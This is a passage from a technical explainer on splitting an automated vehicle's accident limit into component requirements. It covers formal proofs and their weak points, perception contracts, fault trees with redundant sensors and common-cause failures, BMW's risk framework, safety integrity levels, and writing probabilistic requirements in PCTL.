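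However, both the wide and the narrow tolerance are violated if the detector misses a pedestrian completely, or if a programming error stops the planner from braking at all. Separate assumptions help with small errors, but the limits for complete failures, which are the most likely to kill someone, stay at 0.0000006 for *sense* and 0.0000001 for *plan*.

### The surroundings and the harmless violations

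M2 has no limit of its own. Krook and colleagues assume it without supporting evidence and say that developers must validate it for the roads where the vehicle may drive. Until then, the correct bound is 0.01 plus the probability that M2 is false during an encounter. If one pedestrian in 500 moves faster than assumed, the total is 0.012, which exceeds the limit even if all three components perform as required. Developers could set aside 0.002 for the surroundings and divide the other 0.008 among the components.

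How often pedestrians break M2 depends heavily on the speed range it allows. The paper gives no unit for the maximum speed of 10. Few people can sprint at 10 metres per second, but anyone running for a bus might exceed 10 kilometres per hour. Since v_p can't be negative, M2 also excludes a pedestrian who gets halfway across the road and turns back. Designers can widen the range to include such people, but the vehicle will have to leave more room.

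The argument is also too pessimistic because it counts every broken assumption as a crash. Suppose *sense* puts a pedestrian 2 m too far away, but the pedestrian is still 60 m ahead and never leaves the pavement. This breaks M3 but has no consequences. If only one violation in 50 led to an impact (an invented figure), a vehicle that used up its whole allowance would hit a pedestrian in 0.02 percent of encounters instead of 1 percent. The manufacturer would have paid for components that were much better than the norm required.

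Developers could loosen the limits if they knew how often a violation leads to an impact. But that depends on how the planner responds, how well the brakes work and what the pedestrian does next. To find out, they would have to study the whole vehicle in traffic again, which the method was meant to avoid.

### Doubts about the proof

The calculation so far assumes that the proof can be trusted. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) lists what can go wrong with one. The basic requirements may be wrong, which he considers the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. He leaves this out of his assessment of proofs because it would undermine the whole safety case, with or without a proof. Engineers may also translate correct requirements incorrectly into formal language, or leave a gap between the model and the program that runs. Finally, the proof tool may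 have a bug. Rushby considers this the least of the problems, although outsiders tend to worry about it most. He knows of no case in which a false result from one of the major tools went unnoticed and was used elsewhere.

Selvaraj worries most about incorrect translation. When researchers ran automated checks on several formal specifications written without such tools, they found flaws in most of them. Selvaraj uses [M]¬collision to show how easily a translation can go wrong. The formula concerns the state at the end of a run, so if the modeller isn't careful, a vehicle could drive through a pedestrian, end the run in a permitted state and count as safe.

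Assumptions can also be so strong that the proof becomes worthless. If someone mistyped M2 so that the pedestrian's speed had to be both above 10 and below 0, no pedestrian could satisfy it, and a tool could prove "no impacts" for a car without brakes. Selvaraj describes two less obvious versions of the problem. In one, the controller never brakes, but the modelled obstacles always move out of its way. In the other, the assumptions exclude every situation in which the controller would have to act. With Krook and two other colleagues, he proved conditions that rule out both errors and tried them on a faulty controller and a correct one. As a more general precaution, Rushby recommends testing the model with statements that should be provable and others that should not. Here, one of the latter could be "a car without brakes is safe".

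Engineers have to repeat much of this work for every new problem. Krook points out that they can reuse the evidence for a proof tool, but have to justify the model of a particular planner and its surroundings each time.

To include such doubts in the calculation, one can ask how likely it is that the software is perfect, an idea that Rushby credits to the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood. Perfect software never fails, however long it runs. If one makes the very cautious assumption that imperfect software fails every time, the probability of a failure is at most the probability that the software is imperfect. Applied to the pedestrian example, the same reasoning gives

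P(impact) ≤ 0.01 + P(model or proof flawed).

Rushby thinks an assessor could plausibly assign a probability of about 0.0001 to an incorrect translation, about the same to a gap, and 0.00001 or less to an error in the proof tool. Together they come to about 0.0002, which is small next to 0.01 but 200 times the limit for impacts above 40 km/h, so even flawless components couldn't bring the total below that limit. Rushby's figures are expert judgements about fairly small and simple programs, and a model of pedestrians in a city is probably harder to get right. He leaves open whether an assessor could ever credibly claim a probability as low as 0.000001.

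A flaw in the proof would be present in every vehicle that relies on it, so the 0.0002 is not a share of encounters. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest imagining all the programs that the same kind of development process might have produced for the same problem. The probability of imperfection is the share of these programs that have a fault. A manufacturer gets only one of them. Most likely it has no fault, and the 0.01 applies. If it does have one, the proof provides no limit on impacts for any vehicle in the fleet.

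### Perception contracts

Researchers working on machine learning for aircraft and cars have developed a similar method called perception contracts. A learned component usually has no specification, since nobody can say in advance what a neural network should output for every possible image. A perception contract provides one by defining which readings the perception system may return for each true state of the vehicle.

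The contract must meet two conditions. *Conformance* means the real perception system stays within the permitted set. *Correctness* means the vehicle remains safe for every reading in that set. M3 is essentially such a contract, with permitted readings extending to x_p + ε for a pedestrian ahead at x_p. An early version of the idea, in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), starts with an ideal vehicle that always knows its true position. Engineers prove this vehicle is safe, then look for a set of readings that preserves the proof.

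Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the method to an aircraft that lands by camera and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. To fit the contract to data, their algorithm collects readings for many positions and lighting conditions, finds the typical reading for each position, and draws a margin around it wide enough to include the required share of the data. Unlike ε, this margin can vary with position, so a vehicle's contract could allow an error of several metres for a distant pedestrian but require accuracy close up.

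Li and colleagues face the same trade-off as the designers of M3. They can always achieve conformance by making the margin wide enough, but the proof of safety may then fail. If it does, their algorithm narrows the conditions under which the system may operate until the proof succeeds or the algorithm finds a case in which the system really is unsafe. A low sun, for example, turned out to be a possible danger. For a car, narrowing the conditions would mean reducing the operational design domain instead of the speed.

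To estimate conformance, they use a standard statistical bound. If a share p̂ of n random samples satisfies the contract, then with confidence 1 − α the true share p is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n).

The bound is rather loose. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.6 percent of readings violate the contract would take about 42,000 samples, even if none of them violated it. The bound also applies only to a contract fixed before the samples were drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples, so a reliable figure would need fresh data.

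In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use contracts while the vehicle is driving. For each reading, their system works out which true states could have produced it, then steers and brakes for the riskiest. They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe as long as perception conforms to the contract. They tested the system in a driving simulator on 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. In each, a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With two neural networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, it completed only the nine in clear weather. The correction let it complete 33 of the other 45 safely and made the trips 2.8 percent longer on average.

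In the remaining 12 scenarios, Miao and colleagues found that perception had not conformed to the contract. On test data it conformed for 91.2 percent of readings, and the violation rate of 8.8 percent per reading is almost fifteen times the 0.6 percent that the illustration allows *sense* for a whole encounter. The car still completed 42 of the 54 scenarios safely, so presumably many of the violations did no harm. The results also varied with the steering controller. With the same neural networks, the correction worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller and in only 6 of 15 with another. A fixed limit for *sense* doesn't reflect such differences.

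### Experience with real software

Parts of the method have worked on real vehicle software. Selvaraj modelled a program that manages lane changes and checked whether the vehicle always moves to the side it has indicated. Two tools found a sequence of steps in which it did not, and reviews and simulation confirmed that the bug was in the actual code.

Krook and four colleagues used a model checker to develop a supervisor that brings a vehicle to a safe stop when its satellite positioning or one of its planners fails. They alternated between designing, programming and checking. The supervisor was easy to integrate and showed no errors in simulation or in the vehicle, although these tests were not exhaustive. The weak point was having to update the model by hand whenever the program changed. If someone forgot, the proof would apply to a program that the vehicle no longer used.

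Neither project had to divide an accident limit among components. Krook and colleagues expect their full method to be worthwhile only for systems where the proof takes less effort than the testing it replaces. Some designs may be impossible to model in the chosen language. A component's specification may also turn out to be too hard to verify, and the developers would then face a costly redesign. Krook and colleagues say case studies of complex systems are still needed to validate the approach.

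## Dividing the limit when components back each other up

Hardly any single detector could meet a limit of 0.0000006 missed pedestrians per encounter. But many automated vehicles have several kinds of sensor. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, for example, uses 27 sensors (Richter, Puig Walz et al., *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, 2023). If the system misses a pedestrian only when two sensors both miss, each sensor's miss rate can be much higher than the limit for the whole system. How much higher depends on whether the sensors tend to miss the same pedestrians.

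### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a system failure, the top event, back to the component failures that can cause it. Gates connect the failures. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Engineers first used fault trees in 1961, for a missile launch control system, according to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025). NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a calculation that gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

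For an OR gate with inputs A and B, the exact formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose the planner fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the brakes in 3, independently of each other. The probability that at least one fails is 0.001 + 0.003 − 0.000003 = 0.003997. Leaving out the last term gives 0.004, the union bound.

For an AND gate the formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

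If the failures are independent, the second factor is P(B). A camera and a radar that each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 then both miss the same pedestrian in 1 case in 10,000. But if the radar misses half of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 case in 200, so adding the radar only halves the risk.

Larger trees are easier to handle as a list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of component failures that together cause the top event, where every failure in the group is needed. Jahanian's example is a safety function with two detection paths and two valves, which fails if both paths fail or both valves fail. It has seven minimal cut sets, all of them pairs. Each valve has a probability of about 0.0066 of being out of order, so the pair of valves contributes 0.0066² ≈ 0.000043. The other six pairs together add only 0.000002, so better sensors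 would hardly help. By the union bound, the sum of the cut sets' probabilities is never lower than the probability of the top event, even if the cut sets share components.

The same arithmetic turns a system limit into component limits. In the pedestrian example, *sense* may fail in 6 encounters in 1,000. If *sense* consists of two independent sensors and either can trigger the brakes, each may miss 77 pedestrians in 1,000, because 0.077² ≈ 0.006. For the strict limit of 0.0000006, each may miss about 1 in 1,300.

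The result is only as reliable as the probabilities in the fault tree. Richter and colleagues checked the sources behind a published fault tree for automated vehicles and found that the radar figure came from a 1954 publication and that the source for the lidar and camera figures described them as arbitrary.

### Three sensors and a vote

If either of two sensors can trigger the brakes, either can also trigger them for an object that isn't there. A common compromise is to use three sensors and brake when at least two detect something. A single faulty sensor can then neither cause braking nor prevent it.

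Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use such a voter to introduce the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their example, a camera, a lidar and a radar meet 1,000 representative pedestrians. One sensor misses none of them, another misses one and the third misses two. The failure probability of each sensor is estimated as

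(misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2),

which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. This formula starts from the assumption that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and takes the average after allowing for the data. It prevents a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters from counting as perfect.

The voter fails if at least two sensors miss. If they miss independently, the probability is

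p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

Each of the three products includes the encounters in which all three sensors miss, so the last term subtracts the two extra counts. Here the products add up to (2 + 3 + 6) ÷ 1002² ≈ 0.000011, and the last term is negligible. With the raw shares of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, the result would be 0.000002, about five times lower.

To reach the same estimate by testing the voter as a whole, engineers would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure, since 1 ÷ 91,000 ≈ 0.000011. Werling and colleagues round this to 100,000, a hundred times the 1,000 encounters in the example. Testing the sensors separately only has to establish that each one misses roughly one or a few pedestrians in 1,000. The much lower estimate for the voter comes from multiplying the sensors' miss rates, which assumes that the sensors fail independently.

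### Common-cause failures

Werling and colleagues assume independence because the three sensors use different physical principles, but they also describe cases in which this assumption fails. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Rain delays detection and also makes the road slippery.

Weather can make two sensors dependent even if neither affects the other. Suppose fog is present in 1 percent of encounters, and each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall but only in fog (invented figures). Each then misses 1 in 10 in fog. If the misses are independent within the fog, both sensors miss in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all encounters. Multiplying the two overall rates would give 0.000001, which is a hundred times too low.

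A fault tree can include such a common-cause failure as a separate basic event that disables all the channels at once, as *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) does for a system with two channels. If something blinds all three of BMW's sensors with a probability of 0.0001, the voter's failure probability becomes

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000011 ≈ 0.000111.

The common cause accounts for 90 percent of this. Making every sensor ten times better would reduce the independent part a hundredfold, but the total would fall only to about 0.0001, still more than 160 times the strict limit for *sense*.

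The original test would probably not have revealed the problem, because a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90 percent chance of containing no event with a probability of 0.0001. To rule out such events by testing alone, engineers would need about as many encounters as for a test of the whole voter, and would lose most of the hundredfold saving. They therefore have to make independence plausible in other ways. For example, Werling and colleagues train the neural networks for the three channels on separate data. Reliability engineers also have formulas for dependent failures, such as the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures affects all the components. A sensor with a failure probability of 0.002 and a share of 5 percent would give the 0.0001 used here. Werling and colleagues point out that this share is difficult to estimate because the failures are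 already rare.

### Limits that don't rely on independence

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) examines what can be concluded about a vehicle when nobody knows how the failures are related. Its simplified vehicle drives along a straight road and must stop for stationary objects. The vehicle estimates the distance to an object several times and brakes as soon as one estimate falls below a threshold. It hits the object only if every estimate made in time to stop is too long, so the estimates back each other up. The assumption about *sense* in the pedestrian example was stricter because it required every estimate to be accurate.

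The probability that all the estimates are too long can't exceed the probability that any particular one is. So if the last estimate that still leaves room to stop is too long with a probability below 0.001, the vehicle hits fewer than 1 in 1,000 objects, however the errors are related. With less than one object per 100 km, that is less than one collision per 100,000 km, the target in the example.

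To derive a necessary condition, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that successive errors are independent. They consider this the most favourable realistic case, since errors tend to repeat. With three estimates, each too long with probability p, the vehicle then hits an object with probability p³. If p is above 0.1, this exceeds 0.001, and with one object per 100 km the vehicle misses its target even if the errors are independent. If p is between 0.001 and 0.1, the error rate alone doesn't determine whether the vehicle meets its target, and engineers have to find out how strongly the errors are related.

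This approach also needs much less data than a test of the whole vehicle. For a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues set limits of 0.001 for both the error probability and the number of objects per kilometre. If the true values are half those limits, about 16,000 perception samples have an 80 percent chance of confirming the first limit, and 26,500 km of observed road have the same chance of confirming the second. Confirming both limits establishes the target with 90 percent confidence, but the chance of doing so is only about 64 percent if the two sets of data are independent. Reaching the same confidence by driving the finished vehicle would take 2.3 million km without a collision. This saving requires test objects that represent those on the road, but unlike the voter's saving, it doesn't require independent failures. The example ignores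 the danger of unnecessary braking.

The same worst-case reasoning applies to BMW's voter. Every voter failure involves at least two sensor misses, so the voter's failure probability is at most half the sum of the three sensor probabilities, or (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 1002 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.003. This bound is about 270 times the estimate for independent sensors. In the worst case, the voter would miss three times as many pedestrians as the best sensor alone.

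### BMW's framework

Since a range from 0.000011 to 0.003 is too wide to be useful, Werling and colleagues model the dependence explicitly. They begin with a limit for the vehicle: at each level of severity, it must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do. In their example, drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The engineers then list the hazardous scenarios and give each a provisional share of the permitted risk. For a brief scenario, the injury rate is

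scenarios per hour × P(system fails) × P(collision, given failure) × P(injury, given collision).

Some risks are small enough to accept. Trees falling just in front of the vehicle would cause about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour even if the vehicle never reacted. If the required performance looks impossible to reach, the engineers can change the product, for instance by leaving out automatic lane changes.

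Other scenarios need a safety requirement, such as one in which the vehicle in front steers around a car that has stopped partly in the vehicle's lane. This happens once every 50 hours. If the system does not react, the vehicle always collides, and 10 percent of the collisions are fatal. Let p be the probability that the system fails. If the scenario may cause at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, then 0.02 × p × 1 × 0.1 may not exceed 10⁻⁹, so p may be at most 0.0000005. Showing this directly would take about two million staged encounters without a failure, so the design uses three sensors and a vote. The 0.000011 from the pedestrian example would still be 22 times too high.

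The engineers next describe how each component actually behaves. They use the distance at which each sensor detects the stopped car, because a pass-or-fail measure would count a slightly late detection as a complete miss, even though late braking may still prevent the collision or make it less severe. Experiments on a test track show which conditions affect this distance, and data from customers' cars show how often those conditions occur.

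A stochastic simulation combines these factors. Each run randomly draws a speed, a position for the stopped car, three detection distances and a braking error. The draws preserve known dependencies, so a high speed can shorten the detection distance for all three sensors at once. The voter reacts at the median of the three distances, and the simulation calculates the impact speed and the probability of an injury. In the example, the probability of a severe or fatal injury averaged 0.000056 over 100,000 runs. With one such scenario every 50 hours, this comes to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour, more than seven times the vehicle's limit for all scenarios combined.

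Sensitivity analysis then shows how much each input contributes to the risk. Here the vehicle's speed mattered most, while more accurate braking would hardly have helped. Werling and colleagues rejected a lower top speed because drivers could then use the system too rarely. They also kept the filtering of the sensor signals, which delays braking but prevents false alarms. Instead, they limited how much faster the vehicle may drive than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes, because congestion there made cars stop halfway into the vehicle's lane. They set the limit so that the total risk stayed within the budget.

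Component requirements therefore come from repeated simulation and redesign. This leaves less of the permitted risk unused than adding up worst cases, but changing one sensor can alter the requirements for the others. The method also requires a model of the whole vehicle in traffic, including the dependencies that are hardest to measure. Werling and colleagues say they chose their numbers for clarity, which made them less realistic. They report that BMW's system is operating within the expected norms, but give no accident or failure rates.

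Werling and colleagues developed the framework partly because existing standards offer little help with breaking a vehicle-level criterion down into component performance that engineers can verify. ISO 21448, the standard for performance deficiencies, suggests doing this, but they complain that it is vague about how and merely mentions simulation and sensitivity analysis. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, assumes that someone has already done it.

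### Integrity levels

Fault trees work best for random hardware failures, for which engineers have databases of failure rates. Werling and colleagues see no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. In safety standards, an integrity level can therefore set a numerical limit on random hardware failures, but it also determines how rigorous the development methods must be, which is meant to keep design faults rare enough.

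In IEC 61508, each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, so the effect of redundancy on hardware is easy to calculate. Each valve in Jahanian's example has a failure probability in the range for level 2, and two independent valves together reach the range for level 4. But if 5 percent (an invented figure) of a valve's failures also disabled the other valve, the pair would fail with a probability of about 0.0004, which is in the range for level 3. Even a hardware figure good enough for level 4 doesn't account for design faults, and the developers still have to use the methods required for that level.

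ISO 26262 has levels A to D, with D the strictest, plus a category, QM, for functions that need no special safety measures. Engineers look up the level in a table using the ratings from the hazard analysis, without calculating a permitted failure probability. For level D, Werling and colleagues cite a limit of 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. The partly blocked lane is rated only level B, although the permitted 0.0000005 failures per encounter amount to 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is on the border between the two highest levels of IEC 61508. At level B, developers have to check the voter's program code with analysis tools and run tests that reach every line and branch, but they don't have to calculate the rate of random hardware failures.

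ISO 26262 allows developers to split a requirement between redundant elements with lower levels, which is called decomposition. For example, two level B elements can together fulfil a level D requirement. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to fulfil the original requirement alone. BMW's sensor channels don't qualify, because each will occasionally miss something even when it works as built. Each channel therefore keeps the full level B, even though the vote protects the vehicle from a fault in any one of them. Werling and colleagues consider this a shortcoming of the standard and propose linking its levels to failure probabilities, as IEC 61508 does.

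Civil aviation also divides a numerical target. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a limit of one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems. If 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once per billion hours.

But a low probability is not enough if a single failure could be catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, designers should assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure is, and make sure that the result isn't catastrophic. A set of failures counts as a single failure unless the designers can show that they are independent. If BMW's voter were in an aircraft and its failure could be catastrophic, the designers would have to deal with the common cause whether its probability was 0.0001 or a thousand times lower. Numerical analysis is meant only to supplement engineering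 judgement. The FAA treats design errors separately, through development assurance, which is systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation.

### When the order of failures matters

An ordinary fault tree records which components have failed but not in what order. Suppose a vehicle has a main computer, a backup computer and a switch between them. If the switch jams first, the vehicle can't change to the backup when the main computer fails. But a jam doesn't matter if the vehicle has already changed to the backup. An AND gate would count both cases as system failures. If the switch and main computer fail at the same constant rate, the calculated probability is twice the true one.

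Dynamic fault trees add gates for such cases. A priority-AND gate triggers only if its inputs fail in a set order, as *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) explains. A spare gate represents a backup that is less likely to fail, or can't fail at all, until it is needed. For example, a computer with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour has a 9.5 percent chance of failing within 10,000 hours. If two of them run from the start, the chance that both fail in that time is 0.91 percent. If the second stays off until the first fails, and the switch always works, the chance is 0.47 percent.

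*Model-Based Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2017) uses dynamic fault trees to compare three designs for automated driving. In each design, several computing paths turn sensor data into a planned course. The researchers, from BMW and RWTH Aachen University, used assumed failure rates that don't describe any real BMW system.

| Design | ISO 26262 levels | Failure within 10,000 hours | Mean time to failure |
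|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal paths and a voter | B for each path, D for the voter | 1.6% | 86,000 hours |
| Normal path, checked against a safety path | QM and D | 1.0% | 342,000 hours |
| Main path with a backup that stays off until needed | D and B | 1.0% | 285,000 hours |

The last two designs are about equally likely to fail within 10,000 hours, but the one with the safety path has a 5.2 percent chance of losing some functions in that time, compared with 1.6 percent for the other. The choice of hardware mattered more. When Ghadhab and colleagues put the normal and safety paths on the same computer, the probability of failure rose from 1 to 6 percent, because one fault could then disable both.

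Even a 1 percent probability of failure in 10,000 hours averages one failure per million hours, a hundred times the level D limit. More computing paths could not have brought the rate down to the limit, because the vehicle needs all four of its actuators. At the assumed rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour each, the probability that at least one of them fails in 10,000 hours is 0.4 percent.

The software calculates the results by converting each tree into a Markov chain, whose states can record what has failed and in what order. The largest tree had 305 elements and produced a chain with 3.9 million states, which took ten and a half minutes to build. An approximation with a relative error of 3 percent needed 325,000 states and took 22 seconds.

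## Writing probabilistic requirements in PCTL

Engineers can use a Markov chain to calculate many probabilities besides that of a failure within 10,000 hours, such as the probability of a collision before the road clears or of a warning coming in time. They first have to state each requirement precisely enough for software to check it, and PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) is a widely used language for this.

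PCTL developed from CTL, a logic for models without probabilities. A CTL requirement concerns either every path through a model or at least one path, for example "no path leads to a collision". PCTL replaces these with a limit on probability, as *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) explains. For example, a PCTL requirement can limit the total probability of the paths leading to a collision to 0.01. Hansson and Jonsson introduced PCTL for Markov chains in 1994. In *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (1995), Bianco and de Alfaro extended it to models that also contain choices, and named reliability and performance as properties engineers could specify with it.

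### State formulas and path formulas

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a single state. A path formula is true or false for a path, which is an endless sequence of states that the system might pass through. With Φ for state formulas and ψ for path formulas, the grammar is

Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ | P⋈p[ψ]

ψ ::= X Φ | Φ₁ U Φ₂ | Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂

The vertical bars separate the alternatives. The letter a stands for a label such as *collision*, ⋈ for one of the signs <, ≤, ≥ and >, p for a number between 0 and 1, and k for a number of steps.

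The operator X means "next", and X Φ is true for a path if Φ holds after one step. The operator U means "until", and Φ₁ U Φ₂ is true for a path if it reaches a state where Φ₂ holds and Φ₁ holds in every state before that. The bounded until, U≤k, also requires the path to reach that state within k steps.

F and G are common abbreviations built on these operators. F Φ ("eventually") is short for true U Φ, so it holds if the path ever reaches a state where Φ holds. G Φ ("always") holds if Φ holds in every state of the path, like □ in linear temporal logic. Both have bounded versions, such as F≤10 for "within ten steps". The grammar has no negation for path formulas, but engineers can still use G because P≥0.99[G Φ] means the same as P≤0.01[F ¬Φ].

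P≤0.01[ψ] is true in a state if the paths that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at most 0.01. The probability concerns what happens from that state onward, so the same formula can be true in one state and false in another. The earlier chain with the states *clear road*, *pedestrian ahead* and *collision* shows the difference. Each step lasts an hour, and *clear* is the label of *clear road*:

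| Path formula | In words | Probability from *clear road* | Probability from *pedestrian ahead* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X collision | a collision in the next step | 0 | 0.01 |
| ¬clear U collision | a collision before the road is clear | 0 | 0.01 |
| F≤10000 collision | a collision within 10,000 steps | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |
| F collision | a collision at some time | 1 | 1 |
| G ¬collision | never a collision | 0 | 0 |

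In a Markov decision process, the probability of a path formula depends on the strategy. *Property Specification*, part of the manual for the PRISM model checker, therefore defines P so that the limit must hold for every strategy. An upper limit applies to the highest probability any strategy can produce, and a lower limit to the lowest. In the pedestrian example with two actions, P≤0.01[¬clear U collision] is false in *pedestrian ahead* because driving past has a collision probability of 0.1, even though braking meets the limit at 0.01.

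Under this definition, P≤0.05[¬clear U collision] and P>0.05[¬clear U collision] are both false, because braking keeps the probability below 0.05 and driving past raises it above 0.05. If the first formula is false, it therefore doesn't follow that the vehicle is dangerous under every strategy. To look for a strategy that meets several limits at once, engineers use a separate type of query, which PRISM marks with the word "multi". Inside that query, the same limits require only that one suitable strategy exists.

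Engineers can also leave out the limit and write P=?, or Pmax=? for the highest probability over all strategies. The software then returns the probability, so they can see whether a design misses its limit slightly or by a factor of ten.

### From sentences to formulas

For a model of a single encounter, which ends when the vehicle has passed the pedestrian or hit them, the requirement derived from the risk norm is

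P≤0.01[F collision].

In the chain above, a vehicle that sometimes hits a pedestrian is certain to do so eventually, so this formula is false for it. Engineers instead need P≤0.01[¬clear U collision], which counts only collisions before the road clears. This second formula is true in *pedestrian ahead*, where the probability is exactly 0.01, but would be false with < in place of ≤.

A model that distinguishes the severity of impacts can have several limits in one formula. With the limits for an urban road at 50 km/h, two of the five parts would be

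P≤0.01[F impact_below_10] ∧ P≤0.000001[F impact_above_40].

The method of Krook and colleagues needs a separate proof for each class to achieve this. Here one formula is enough, but the model must contain the probability of each impact speed.

Some requirements cover a period. "The probability of a collision within 10,000 hours is at most 0.01" becomes

P≤0.01[F≤10000 collision].

The formula is true for a vehicle that starts on a clear road and false for one that starts with a pedestrian ahead, so engineers have to specify the starting state. The bound counts steps, and only the model determines how long a step lasts. If engineers changed the step length to one second without changing the formula, it would cover less than three hours of driving. To cover the original period, the bound would have to be 36,000,000.

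A requirement that applies whenever something happens needs one P inside another. "Whenever an incursion occurs, detect it within 10 steps with probability above 0.9999" could concern an aircraft or vehicle that enters a runway while another aircraft is using it. In PCTL it is

P≥1[G(incursion ⇒ P>0.9999[F≤10 detected])].

The inner part is true in a state if the probability of detection within ten steps is above 0.9999. The outer part requires this in every reachable state labelled *incursion*.

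The words "every state" make the requirement stricter than a limit on the average. If the model has separate states for day and night, the nested formula sets the same limit for both, so good daytime results can't make up for bad results at night, even if the system rarely operates then.

The same strictness can cause a good detector to fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that glare has a 1 in 20,000 chance of blinding the camera for ten steps at the start of each incursion, and that the detector otherwise always succeeds. It misses only half as many incursions as the requirement permits. But the incursion continues while the camera is blind, so the model has a state labelled both *incursion* and *blinded*. Detection within ten steps is impossible from that state, which makes the whole formula false. The engineers probably meant the limit to apply once, when the incursion begins, rather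 than at every step of it. The word "whenever" could mean either, so they have to decide before they can write the formula.

### One event or a whole mission

A limit of 0.0001 on missing an incursion doesn't limit how many incursions an aircraft misses over its service life. Suppose it meets 100 of them and misses each with probability 0.0001, independently of the others. The probability of at least one miss is

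1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 percent. For a fleet that meets 10,000 incursions it is 63 percent. The requirement for each incursion stays the same in both cases, because the nested formula checks one state at a time and never adds up the misses.

To limit the risk over the whole service life, engineers can put the probability outside:

P≥0.99[G(incursion ⇒ F≤10 detected)].

This formula concerns the probability that the aircraft detects every incursion in time. That probability is 0.99005 here, so the aircraft just meets the requirement. The model needs an end to the service life, after which no more incursions occur, because otherwise the formula would be false for any detector that ever fails.

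Engineers can use the union bound to convert a limit per mission to a limit per event. If the probability of missing at least one incursion during a mission must be at most 0.0001, and the aircraft meets 100 incursions, a limit of 0.000001 per incursion is enough. This calculation works only if engineers know the maximum number of incursions to expect, which again depends on exposure.

It also matters whether misses are independent. Suppose that one detector in 10,000 leaves the factory dead and all the others work perfectly. An average detector still misses an incursion with probability 0.0001, and the expected number of misses in 100 incursions is still 0.01. But the probability of at least one miss is only 0.0001, because all the misses occur on the few aircraft with dead detectors. This design easily satisfies the mission formula. It violates the nested formula if the model has a state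 for a dead detector, because an aircraft in that state never detects an incursion. Both formulas are reasonable requirements. The mission formula limits the risk for an average aircraft over its whole life, while the nested formula limits the risk to people on the runway even when they meet an aircraft with a dead detector.

### Requirements that need PCTL*

The mission formula isn't valid PCTL because it has F≤10 inside G with no P between them, and PCTL allows only state formulas inside a path operator. PCTL* removes this restriction. Its path formulas can contain other path formulas, combined with "and", "or" and "not", so any linear temporal logic formula can go inside a P.

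PRISM accepts such formulas and gives several examples. One requires, with a probability above 0.99, that the system eventually receives a request and sends an acknowledgement in the very next step:

P>0.99[F(request ∧ X ack)].

Another asks for the probability of an error that nobody ever repairs. Both concern the relation between two events on the same path.

PCTL loses such relations because every path operator needs its own P. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail during a journey with a probability of at most 0.01. Engineers can write this in PCTL as P≤0.01[F camera_failed] ∧ P≤0.01[F radar_failed]. The probability that both fail on the same journey could still be anything from 0 to 0.01, depending on whether they share causes. PCTL* can limit it directly:

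P≤0.0001[F camera_failed ∧ F radar_failed].

Engineers can often avoid PCTL* by adding memory to the model. If a failed sensor stays failed and the model records it, the joint failure is a property of a single state, and P≤0.0001[F(camera_failed ∧ radar_failed)] is plain PCTL. For the mission requirement, they could add a label *missed* that stays on after the first missed incursion, and write P≤0.01[F missed]. This makes the formula easier to read, but it enlarges the model, and an error in the code that sets the label could make the requirement meaningless.

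### Averages, costs and continuous time

PCTL has no operator for the share of time that a system spends in some condition over the long run. PRISM adds one, S. One of its examples,

S<0.01[num_sensors < min_sensors],

requires that in the long run the probability of having too few working sensors is below 0.01. At that limit, a vehicle in continuous use could lack sensors for 36 seconds of every hour or for almost 88 hours in a row once a year. Engineers who care about the difference need an additional requirement, such as a limit on how long an outage may last.

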